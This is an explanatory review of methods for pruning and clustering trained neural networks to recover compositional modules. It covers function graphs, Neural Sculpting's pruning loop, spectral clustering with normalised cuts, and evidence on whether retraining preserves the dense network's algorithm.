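# Pruning and clustering trained neural networks to find their compositional structure

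## What it means for a trained network to contain modules

A neural network computes one large function out of many small ones. Training sets its parameters, but nobody specifies the intermediate steps. A network that performs a task well may compute simpler functions and combine their results, as a program does, or it may work in a way that has no separable steps. One way to find out is to remove the connections the network doesn't need, group what remains, and interpret the groups as parts of an algorithm. Researchers call these parts modules, though their definitions vary.

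If a network contains modules, an analyst could study them one at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, hope to inspect each module's function and then combine these partial accounts into an understanding of the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treat modularity as a precondition, because a network that used all of its mechanisms equally on every input would have no separable functional units to find. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), that field assumes that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behaviour and that a sparse subset of the network executes this algorithm. Pruning studies lend some support to these assumptions,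 since they suggest that only a fraction of a network's connections is critical to its performance, but they do not show that this fraction contains a readable algorithm.

### Networks and function graphs

The small functions in a network are its units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers transform it, and the output layer gives the answer. In convolutional networks, which process images, researchers usually count a whole channel (one pattern detector applied across the image) as a single unit. The dense network is the trained network before pruning.

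Pruning sets some weights, or whole units, to zero, with or without retraining the rest. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which weights remain, and those weights form a subnetwork. Clustering sorts units into groups by how they connect or behave.

Saying what a network's parts might correspond to requires a description of its task. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) represents Boolean tasks as function graphs, which are diagrams without loops that run from inputs to outputs. Each intermediate node is a gate (AND, OR, or a gate that passes its value on), and each edge carries a value unchanged or negated. For example, the graph for a task with four binary inputs and the correct answer (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) has two AND gates that feed one OR gate.

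A sub-function is a set of nodes in the graph that together compute something simpler than the whole task, with strong connections among themselves and weak ones to the rest. In this example, x1 AND x2 is a sub-function, and so is x3 AND x4. They are input-separable because they share no inputs. A sub-function is reused if it has two or more outgoing edges. Neither AND gate is reused here, since each feeds only the OR gate, but adding a second output such as (x1 AND x2) AND x5 would make x1 AND x2 a reused sub-function. Reuse in this sense applies to an operation together with its particular inputs. Patil and colleagues note that a network that routes data along fixed paths has to learn AND separately for each pair of inputs.

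A compositional algorithm computes sub-functions separately and combines their results. A network would follow one on this task if some of its units computed x1 AND x2, others computed x3 AND x4, and later units took the OR. Nothing in the task forces this. By the distributive law, the same sixteen-row truth table also belongs to

(x1 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x4) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x4),

where every first-level gate mixes the two pairs of inputs. A network could also recognise, one by one, the seven input rows whose answer is 1. All of these procedures score perfectly, so accuracy cannot tell them apart.

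The modules found also depend on the number of layers. Patil and colleagues trained and pruned networks on a Boolean task with a five-level function graph. Networks at least that deep yielded all the sub-functions in the graph. Shallower ones yielded the input-separable sub-functions but merged the intermediate and output sub-functions into a single module. The merging is not necessarily an error, because the same Boolean function also has a graph with fewer levels.

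### Structural and functional modules

A structural module is a group of units defined by its connections. Filan and colleagues look for groups with strong connections inside and weak connections to the outside, using only the learned weights and not the data or the units' activations. Other methods group units that connect to the rest of the network in the same way, so two units in the same layer can belong together without being connected to each other, because they feed the same later units.

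A functional module is a part of the network that computes one sub-function and can be removed without destroying the others. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define it as the subset of weights responsible for a chosen function, such as one subtask of the original task. They also distinguish composition from specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and from reuse, which means using the same weights when a function recurs. Neither property guarantees that the network combines its modules into a compositional solution.

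Structural modules need not be functional ones. The clearest demonstration comes from Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, who built the structure in by hand and then checked whether function followed. Their network had two densely connected halves of 25 units, and each half saw its own handwritten digit. Which of the two digits the network had to report depended on whether both were odd or even alike. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other a single bit. The experimenters varied the fraction p of possible connections between the halves, and with it the standard structural score Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For this design

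Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 when every cross-connection exists to 0.5 when none does. Even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than about 11% of the cross-connections remain, the halves showed only weak specialisation on three different measures. In an earlier version with 100 units per half, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures began to rise only beyond Q = 0.49. These are toy networks on one kind of task, and the threshold will surely differ elsewhere. But they are enough to refute the general inference from separate wiring to separate jobs.

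The inference fails in the other direction too. Csordás and colleagues point out that units can act as wires. Two functions may use different weights but pass through the same units, and grouping the units then can't separate them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found functions that no grouping of units they tried could separate cleanly. They trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back in at each time step) on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them, meaning that removing one part harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. In networks whose units used the smooth tanh function, assigning units to tasks gave a dissociation index of 0.00, and a search for a better assignment reached 0.08. When they allowed the parts to be directions in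 the space of all the units' activity, the index rose to 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear map. The optimisation that found these directions used the task labels, so the experiment shows that a separation exists but not that it could be found without the labels. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, is another reason to doubt that units are always the right parts.

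### Three things a method might recover

Suppose someone trains a network on the four-input task above, prunes it, clusters what is left, and finds two groups that feed a third. The result looks like the function graph. It could reflect the decomposition of the task, the algorithm of the dense network, or the algorithm of the pruned network.

If the pruned network still gives the right answer on all sixteen rows, and its two groups use different inputs, then the task can be decomposed that way. Other decompositions may also work, and the dense network may never have used this one.

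A language model may not compute a task in the steps a person would use. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models tasks of the form g(f(x)), such as finding the birth year of a film's director. They then translated the model's intermediate states into words, layer by layer, to see whether f(x) appeared before the answer. When a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym appeared clearly before the translation. On the film task, the model reached correct birth years with no detectable trace of the director. This absence is weaker evidence than the antonym's presence, because the model may represent the director in a form the method cannot read, but interventions on the model supported the same division. The model therefore seems to use two steps for the antonym task but not for the film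 task, although a person would use two steps for both.

A dense network's answers can also reflect the task's structure when its wiring shows no sign of it. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a task in which two outputs depended only on x1 and x2 and two others only on x3 and x4. To measure how strongly each input was connected to each output, they multiplied the weight magnitudes along every path between them and summed over paths. With one hidden layer, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the relevant ones. With two or three hidden layers, they could not establish this for both pairs of inputs, even though the networks answered every case correctly. Presumably the contributions of the irrelevant inputs cancelled out or were too small to change an answer. The difference appeared after pruning, so the clean diagram describes the pruned network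 and shows structure that was not evident in the wiring of the deeper dense networks.

Inferring the dense network's algorithm from the pruned one is the step that most needs its own evidence, because choosing which weights to keep can itself create a solution. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), masking untrained networks without changing their random weights produced subnetworks that classified images well, even though there was no learned algorithm to uncover. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), a masked random ResNet-50 matched a smaller, trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark. Béna and Goodman (2021), who used masks as one of their measures, checked for this problem and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones. Masks can therefore detect structure learned in training,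 but a working subnetwork is not proof that they have done so.

Retraining after pruning can also lead a network to a new solution. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) avoids training a pruned language model on the correct answers because it could relearn the task through whatever path survived, and the small circuit would then no longer describe the original computation. He instead trains it to match the original model's full output distribution, and acknowledges that this constrains the outputs but not the internals.

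Pruning can also mislead by leaving things out, because a dense network may have backup components that the pruned one lacks. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) compared four pruned circuits with the language models they came from and found that the connections important to the model were also important to the circuit. This is encouraging evidence, and it is the right kind because it comes from intervening on the full model as well as the circuit. The paper still advises verifying any insight from a circuit on the full model wherever possible.

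### Saving connections as a cause of modules

The idea that pressure to save connections produces modules comes from biology. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that saving wiring might make brains modular as a side effect. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this idea by evolving small networks in simulation.

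The main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels. A network had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained a pattern of interest, so the task divided naturally into one sub-function for each half and an AND that combined their results. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, with 50 trials in each condition. Selection in one condition depended only on performance, while in the other it also favoured a low connection cost, though cost was a factor only a quarter of the time. By default, this cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

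Median modularity (Q) was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 with selection for performance alone. The best division of the network into two groups put the left and right inputs in different groups in 56% of the trials with the cost and in none without it. The connection cost also improved performance, with the median network solving the task perfectly, compared with 98% without the cost. When the task changed from "both halves" to "either half", the networks evolved with the cost took a median of 3 generations to adapt, and the others took 65.

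Clune and colleagues describe the left–right split as functional modularity, but in the terms used here it is structural, because it concerns which inputs share a group. They tested function more directly by looking for a pair of units that computed the answers to the left and right sub-problems perfectly. They found such pairs in 39% of trials with the cost and in none without it. At least 17% of the trials with the cost must therefore have had the split without the pair, though several units could still have computed a sub-function together.

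The experiment also helps to explain why a decomposable task is not enough to produce a modular network. A search for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity found perfect performers throughout the space, including many with high connection costs and little modularity. Selecting for performance alone therefore did not favor modular networks over these. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) later found, similarly, that without a connection cost networks did not evolve to be hierarchical even when the task was.

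When Clune and colleagues wrote, the leading alternative to connection cost as an explanation for modularity was modularly varying goals, in which the environment keeps changing the overall problem while the sub-problems stay the same. Such goals can also produce modular networks, but *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail with other types of network. The evidence for connection costs was also mixed outside evolution. A 1992 simulation of learning within a single network found more modularity when short connections were favourable, but later work with other learning algorithms did not replicate the result.

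This matters for pruning because training adjusts a network's weights gradually, and pruning usually applies the pressure to save connections late. Filan and colleagues cite the evolutionary result as a reason to prune before clustering, but say only that the pressure "plausibly" causes modularity in biological networks. When Clune and colleagues repeated their experiment on a problem that does not decompose (whether any four of the eight pixels were on), the connection cost still raised modularity, though to a lower level than on the retina task. Some of a network's modular structure can therefore come from the pressure to save connections rather than from a division in the task.

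## Pruning a network before looking for structure

In a fully connected network, every input has a path to every output. The wiring is therefore the same whatever the network has learned, and any structure has to be in the connection strengths. Patil and colleagues first checked whether ordinary training makes these strengths reflect the sub-functions of a task. They concluded that it generally doesn't, and turned to pruning to reveal the structure. Their evidence came from two tests on small Boolean tasks whose function graphs they knew.

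### Tests on dense networks

The test for input-separable sub-functions is the comparison of path strengths from the previous section, on the task where y1 and y2 depend only on x1 and x2, and y3 and y4 only on x3 and x4. In symbols, the path score for an input i and an output j is

π(i, j) = Σ (over paths p from i to j) Π (over weights w on p) |w|

A network passes if unrelated pairs, such as x1 and y3, have significantly lower scores than related ones. The nine networks had widths of 24, 36 or 48 units. All three networks with one hidden layer passed, and none of the six deeper ones passed for both pairs of inputs. But each comparison used only four scores per group, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

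The other test is for a reused sub-function. The task has four inputs and sixteen outputs, and its function graph narrows in the middle. Three gates read all four inputs, two more gates read those three, and the outputs use each of the two gates eight times. A network that followed this graph would need three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. Patil and colleagues confirmed that a network of this size can learn the task. For larger networks, they added up the strengths of all paths from a hidden layer to the outputs and found the smallest number of units that accounted for 90% of the total. In dense networks, this number was close to the layer's full width and grew as they widened the layer.

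### What path strengths can show

A high path score does not show that an output depends on an input. Take two inputs, x1 and x3, that are always 0 or 1, and a network with two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

y = h1 − h2

Neither sum is ever negative, so ReLU changes nothing and y equals x1 regardless of x3. Yet the path score is 2 for x3 and only 1 for x1, because x3 has two paths to the output and taking absolute values discards the minus sign on one of them.

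Keeping the signs would fix this example, since the two paths from x3 would add to 1 − 1 = 0. But this doesn't work in general, because a ReLU unit passes on changes in its input only when it is active. For example, if y = ReLU(x3) − ReLU(x3 − 0.5), the signed paths also sum to zero, but y rises from 0 to 0.5 when x3 goes from 0 to 1.

A low score is more informative. ReLU never magnifies a change, so changing an input by 1 can change the output (before any final squashing function) by at most π(i, j). A score of zero therefore proves that the output doesn't depend on the input, but a high score doesn't prove that it does. On a task with only sixteen possible input rows, it is easy to test for dependence directly by flipping each input in every row and seeing whether the answer changes.

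The 90% count has a similar weakness. Suppose a layer of 24 units contained eight copies of each of the three gates, all with equally strong outgoing paths. The layer would compute only three different functions, but reaching 90% of the total would take 22 units. A count that grows with width may therefore reflect duplicated units rather than the absence of a reused sub-function.

Patil and colleagues claim only that dense networks lack the structural properties of the sub-functions. Their tests support that claim for these measures of structure, but do not show that the dense networks mixed unrelated inputs or failed to compute the shared gates.

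### How the pruning works

The procedure removes units first and edges second. To choose which units to remove, it estimates how much the network's loss (its error on the validation data) would change without each one. For unit i in hidden layer l, with activation a, the score is

S = | ∂L/∂a × a |

The derivative gives the rate at which the loss L changes as the activation changes, and multiplying it by the activation estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. This linear estimate can be badly wrong. In the cancellation example above, with squared error as the loss, the network fits perfectly, so the derivative is zero and both hidden units score zero, even though removing either would break the network. Patil and colleagues used cross-entropy, a loss whose derivative never quite reaches zero for a finite output, but the score still describes only small changes around the current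 activation.

After training the dense network and recording its validation accuracy, they ran the following loop:

1. Remove a fixed percentage of the original number of hidden units, starting with the lowest scores, along with all of their connections.
2. Train what remains for as many epochs as the dense network, with the same learning-rate schedule.
3. If the accuracy is at least that of the dense network, keep the smaller network and prune again from its current weights.
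4. If the accuracy is lower, return to the last network that passed and halve the percentage. Stop when the step is smaller than a single unit.

With 100 hidden units and a step of 40%, for example, the procedure would try 60 units and then 20. If 20 were too few, it would go back to 60 and try 40. The same loop then prunes edges, removing those with the smallest absolute weights until it can't remove one more. For the handwritten-digit tasks, the accuracy threshold was fixed at 98% or 99%.

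Patil and colleagues use "rewinding" to mean returning to an earlier sparse network. In much of the pruning literature, the word means resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retraining the sparse network from there, as *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) describes. Neural Sculpting continues training from the current weights, so it discards less of what the dense network learned.

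Pruning edges alone was enough for the networks to pass the test for input-separable sub-functions. On the task with the reused sub-function, it usually reduced the second hidden layer to the correct two units. The number of units in the first layer fell considerably but did not settle at three. Patil and colleagues suggest that early rounds of edge pruning remove some connections from every unit, so that no unit keeps the dense connections needed for a gate that reads all four inputs, and there is no pressure to use fewer units. Pruning units first leaves a few units with their connections intact, and edge pruning can then remove some of the connections between them. Networks pruned in this order showed the expected structure on both tests.

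However, unit pruning introduces its own bias. When two sub-functions shared many of their inputs, the intermediate units often ended up in a single module, which Patil and colleagues attribute to the unit-pruning step. A network with few units left may use the same ones for both sub-functions, even if the dense network did not.

The choice of score matters too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares magnitude pruning with a greedy method that repeatedly removes the neuron whose loss raises the training loss least, recalculating after every removal. In networks that spread their computation over many neurons, the greedy method found far smaller circuits, because the neurons' outgoing weights were nearly equal in size and magnitude pruning could not identify which neurons the computation needed. If the network is retrained after pruning, even an accurate measure of the immediate damage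 may not predict its final performance. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found almost no correlation between pruned networks' performance before and after retraining, even in ResNet56, a fairly small image classifier. The Boolean networks are far smaller, so this result may not apply to them.

### Choosing the sparsest result

The sizes of the pruning steps affect the final network. For every combination of architecture, task and random seed, Patil and colleagues tried 14 step sizes for pruning units, from 5% to 70%, and 5 for pruning edges, from 0.5% to 2.5%, and kept the sparsest network. Initial unit steps above 40% typically worked best.

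The structure reported for each trial is the most compact one found in a search over 70 settings. This choice does not use the known function graph, so it isn't circular, but it does favour smaller solutions. One of the Boolean functions also has valid graphs with four or six more edges than the intended one, and many unsuccessful trials ended in one of these. The reported structure therefore need not resemble what an average run would produce or what the dense network computed.

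The learning rate also affected the results. On the task with the reused sub-function, Patil and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers in batches of four examples. The procedure found the intended structure for all four seeds at a learning rate of 0.05, but for none at 0.005. They observe that low learning rates generally left too many connections in place. They used the same rate for the dense training and the retraining, so the experiment doesn't show which stage caused the difference.

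### Gradual pruning and frozen weights

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units until they had nearly converged, then continued training while gradually removing weights on a fixed schedule until 90% were gone. Neural Sculpting instead stops pruning when accuracy falls. In both procedures, the remaining weights keep changing during pruning.

Csordás and colleagues instead froze the trained weights and learned only a mask over them. This is the only one of the three approaches that leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

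Pruning can change what the remaining parts of a network do even when their weights are frozen, because removing some parts changes the inputs to others. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, demonstrated this in GPT-2 with a known circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give someone a drink, the circuit favours "Mary" as the recipient. Removing 30% of the neurons outside the attention heads, without retraining, left all 26 heads in place. But accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below chance, and heads that normally copy the correct name attended mostly to the wrong one. The paper is inconsistent about whether the pruning removed the neurons with the smallest or the largest weights, but either way the heads' own weights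 had not changed. An accuracy threshold would have rejected this network, but the result is still a reason not to infer a component's job from its weights alone.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tried to measure how much of a language model's internal representation survives pruning without retraining. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features, on dense and pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights, 52% of the features had a close match. With Wanda, which also takes the size of a weight's inputs into account, 67% did. These figures are hard to interpret because two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds matched on only 1% to 4% of their features. The comparisons between dense and pruned models apparently used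 the same seed, so the shared starting point may explain much of the agreement.

Pruning methods retrain the network because pruned models generally perform poorly otherwise, as *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2024) notes. As a compromise, *PERP* (2023) retrained only the biases and normalisation parameters of a pruned ResNet-50, about 0.21% of the total, and recovered much of its performance without changing the surviving weights. Full retraining worked better at high sparsity, however. This is a problem for anyone trying to read the wiring, since a network generally has to be very sparse before its diagram becomes legible.

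### Whether retraining preserves the algorithm

Patil and colleagues set out to find the sub-functions of a task, and they present pruning as part of training. Retraining is compatible with that aim, but it is an objection to the further claim that the pruned network reveals the algorithm the dense network was already using.

The cancellation example shows how this claim can fail. The dense network receives x3 through two connections and subtracts one copy from the other. Deleting both connections at once leaves a simpler network that computes y = ReLU(x1), but deleting only one gives the wrong answer for some inputs. A procedure that removes one connection at a time therefore produces a network that makes errors, which retraining has to correct. The retrained network may not use x3 at all. Its diagram would then describe the task correctly but misdescribe the dense network, which did use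 x3.

Retraining can make much larger changes than this. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked its neurons by how strongly each distinguished location names from other words, then removed the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining. Neurons associated with locations had been most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common in layer 4. Part of this shift was inevitable, because the measure ranks neurons against one another and removing the top half moves others up. But individual neurons also changed what they responded to. One in layer 5 had responded most strongly to a mixture of words including "1970" and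 "Bronze". After retraining, its strongest responses included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus".

Someone who examined only the retrained model would conclude that this neuron helped to recognise locations, but that would be false of the original model. However, Lo and colleagues deliberately removed the neurons that seemed most important to the concept, whereas Neural Sculpting removes the neurons that seem least important and checks accuracy after every round. The experiment shows that retraining can move a function to other neurons, but not how often this happens when the pruning is gentler.

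Even when each round of pruning is gentle, the changes to the network accumulate. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) reports that alternating between pruning and retraining removed up to 98% of the connections with little loss of performance, while the weights were "continuously reorganized during pruning". In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks* (2024), networks that began with different random weights converged on similar small wiring patterns after repeated pruning and retraining. The dense networks may all have learned the same algorithm, or the pressure towards sparsity may have led networks with different algorithms to the same solution. The final wiring is consistent with either explanation.

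To separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining, a study needs a dense network that receives the same extra training without being pruned. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) included this control in an evaluation of vision transformers, which classify images. One measure was how well individual units in the last block separated one class of image from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.853 in the original model and 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights and retraining. Retraining without pruning lowered the average further, to 0.773, so retraining alone could account for the drop. Across measures of units, autoencoder features and maps of important pixels, retraining alone had at least as large an effect as pruning in 10 of 14 comparisons.

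Zhang also extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes: a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class when all other nodes were replaced with average values. Pruning 70% of the weights raised a measure of how modular the wiring was, relative to randomly rearranged copies, from 0.27 to 0.54. But the computation became no simpler as measured by circuit size. The circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.8% in the pruned and retrained one, after adjusting them to reproduce their models equally well. Zhang hypothesises that pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. This would help anyone trying to recover the original algorithm, but circuits of similar size could still contain different nodes or use them differently.

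A further experiment by Zhang connects pruning to the original model's circuits. After pruning 70% of the weights in one step without retraining, the model's accuracy on images of American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights in the original alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the drop in the correct class's log probability, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits found in the dense model therefore contained much of what each class depended on. Because the model wasn't retrained, the experiment doesn't show whether retraining repairs the old circuit or creates a new one.

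Some evidence suggests that a pruned network retains similarities to the original, even after retraining. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) found that pruned image classifiers behaved more like their parent networks than separately trained networks did, including on noisy images. *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) studied networks that learn a probability distribution. It found that the effects of the first training persisted after pruning and retraining, and that having the same mask was not enough to explain the resemblance. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* reports that studies of the loss landscape, which maps a network's error across possible weight values, also suggest that iterative magnitude pruning leads to solutions similar to the dense network's. These findings make it less likely that retraining simply starts afresh. But two networks can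 have similar outputs, or similar weights on average, and still differ in the steps that an analyst wants to identify.

A stricter test is to change corresponding parts of the original and pruned networks and see whether their outputs change in the same way. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies this test to pruned networks offered as explanations, which should match the original under internal changes as well as on ordinary inputs. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) likewise distinguishes preserving task performance, which is enough for compression, from preserving the effects of interventions. It tests the latter on image classifiers after replacing selected units with constants or simple functions of the remaining units.

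The most direct test of the retraining objection would start with a dense network whose algorithm is already understood and use interventions to check for that algorithm after each round of pruning and retraining. Existing studies come close to this test but don't perform it. The networks' neurons in *Grokking Can Be Steered* followed wave-like patterns, and the study measured how well sines and cosines described them before and after greedy pruning. Pruning to 95% test accuracy changed the average fit by at most 0.11, in one case from 0.90 to 0.81, so most of the known structure survived. But the pruning apparently involved no retraining, and the fit describes the neurons' responses rather than their causal roles. Zhang did retrain, but compared the circuits' sizes and their overlap between classes without checking whether the same nodes kept the same roles.

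## Grouping the units

After pruning a network, an analyst still needs a rule for deciding which of the remaining units belong together. The rule might group two units because they are strongly connected to each other, connect to the same other units, or respond to the same inputs. These rules can produce different groups even when the network computes its task in exactly the intended steps.

A small network for the task (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) is enough to show this:

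h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

y = h1 + h2

h1 equals 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. h2 does the same for x3 and x4. y is above zero exactly when the correct answer is 1. The network has seven units and six connections, all of weight 1. Since the network follows the function graph, an analyst would presumably want the groups {x1, x2, h1}, {x3, x4, h2} and {y}.

### Spectral clustering of the whole network

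Filan and colleagues turn the network into a weighted graph. Each unit, including inputs and outputs, becomes a node if it has at least one non-zero weight. Each connection becomes an edge, weighted by the absolute value of the connection's weight. In convolutional networks, the nodes are the hidden channels, and the weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link them.

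This graph omits signs and biases (the constants that units add to their sums). Without signs, it hides cancellations, as the path scores did. Biases matter too. In the example, the bias of −1 makes h1 an AND gate, since without it h1 would be positive whenever either input was 1. Two units can therefore look identical in the graph but compute different functions.

A good grouping should have little edge weight between its groups. The degree of a unit is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. If W(X, X̄) is the total weight of the edges between a group X and everything outside it, the normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

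n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Suppose there are two groups of units. The edges inside each group have a total weight of 9, and the edges between the groups have a total weight of 1. An internal edge counts twice towards its group's volume, once for each end, so each group has a volume of 2 × 9 + 1 = 19. The n-cut is 1/19 + 1/19 = 2/19, or about 0.105.

The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by k. Filan and colleagues describe the result as a probability. If you choose a group at random, then choose one of the edge ends in that group, with heavier edges more likely, it is the chance that the chosen edge leads out of the group. This is roughly the share of edge weight that crosses group boundaries. In the example, the two groups have equal volumes, so it is exactly that share, 1/19.

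Dividing by volume discourages groups of one unit, because all of a lone unit's edges leave its group and so it adds 1 to the n-cut. But a small group of units that connect almost only to one another adds almost nothing. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero for this reason in networks trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. They retrained those networks because they judged that the score did not reflect most of the network.

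There is no known efficient way to find the division with the lowest n-cut, so they use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the matrix with the units' degrees on its diagonal. The procedure is:

1. Compute the graph Laplacian L = D − A and its normalised form D⁻¹L.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor.)
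3. Give each unit k coordinates, namely its entries in these eigenvectors.
4. Group the units with k-means, which places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and adjusts the centres until the groups settle.

This works because an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue varies little across heavy edges, so strongly connected units get similar coordinates. The smallest network that matches the numbers above has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, p and q. The connections from a to p and b to q have weight 9, and the connection from b to p has weight 1. The two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.1. The eigenvector for 0 has the same entry for every unit, so it cannot separate them. The eigenvector for 0.1 has the entries 1 for a, 0.9 for p, −0.9 for b and −1 for q, which k-means splits into {a, p} and {b, q}.

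The user has to choose the number of groups, k. With k = 3, the division of the seven-unit network with the lowest n-cut (1/5 + 1/5 + 2/2 = 1.4) is the desired one. With k = 2, the output has to join one of the AND gates, and the weights give no basis for choosing between them.

Filan and colleagues used 12 groups for their main results. Scores for different numbers of groups are not directly comparable. For pruned networks trained on handwritten digits, the average n-cut was 0.33 with 2 groups and 8.88 with 12, which correspond to roughly 17% and 74% of the edge weight crossing group boundaries. The number of groups can also change the conclusion. When they compared networks with shuffled copies, made by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer, the results for 4, 7 and 10 groups agreed with those for 12. With 2 groups, however, none of the 40 trained networks was more clusterable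 than all of its copies. This may be because the two-way split with the lowest n-cut separates the early layers from the late ones, and shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the n-cut of that split.

### Clustering each layer by where its connections lead

Neural Sculpting works on networks that are already sparse and ignores the sizes of the remaining weights. For each unit in a layer, Patil and colleagues make a list with one entry for every unit in later layers: 1 if the first unit can reach it along some path, and 0 otherwise. They then group units with similar lists.

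The grouping is agglomerative: every unit starts alone, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two units is the cosine distance between their lists. If they reach nᵢ and nⱼ later units and have nᵢⱼ of these in common, it is

1 − nᵢⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The distance between two groups is the average over all pairs of their units.

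The merging produces a division for every possible number of groups, so the procedure also needs a way to choose among them. Patil and colleagues adapt the modularity score Q for this. They scale the distances so that they sum to 1, write Aᵢⱼ for the total distance between groups i and j, and compute

M = Σᵢ (Aᵢᵢ − [Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ]²)

The first term is the distance within the groups, and the second is the distance expected by chance. A lower value of M is better because M uses distances where Q uses connections.

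Suppose a layer has four units, with eight units after it. Two of the four reach the same four later units, and the other two both reach the remaining four. M is −0.5 if the units are grouped into these two pairs, −0.375 if one pair is split, and −0.25 if every unit is alone, so the two pairs are the best grouping.

However, M is unreliable at the extremes. It is 0 for a single group, whatever the distances. When every unit is its own group, there are no distances within groups, so M can't be positive, and even a slightly sparse random network gives a negative value. Patil and colleagues therefore search only between these extremes. If M is lowest at either end of the search range or is close to zero, they check the extremes with a separability test.

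The test compares the number of later units that two units both reach with the number expected by chance. If the two units reach oᵢ and oⱼ of the g later units, the expected overlap is oᵢoⱼ/g, and they are separable if their actual overlap is smaller. For example, if each reaches four of eight later units, the expected overlap is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, so they are separable if they have no later units in common.

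To check whether a layer should be one group, the procedure divides it in two, pools the destinations in each half, and tests the halves against each other. In the four-unit layer, the halves share no destinations, although two were expected, so they stay separate. To check whether every unit should be alone, the procedure tests the last pair that would be split. That pair shares four destinations, so it isn't separable.

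This test is weak. Under its own chance model, two units that each reach four of eight later units share none of them 10% of the time, and one or none 37% of the time. Either result counts as separable, because the test only requires the number of shared units to be below its expected value. The model also treats each later unit as an independent trial, but a unit that reaches one later unit also reaches everything that unit feeds.

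The last step merges groups in neighbouring layers into modules. Two groups merge if the connections between them make up at least a fraction δ of all connections leaving the earlier group and at least δ of all those entering the later one. A reused sub-function has connections to several later groups, so it fails the first condition and remains a separate module. Patil and colleagues set δ to 0.9 for Boolean tasks and 0.6 for tasks with handwritten digits. For example, if a group sends 9 of its 10 connections to a later group that receives 12 in total, the fractions are 0.9 and 0.75, so the two groups stay separate when δ is 0.9 but merge when it is 0.6.

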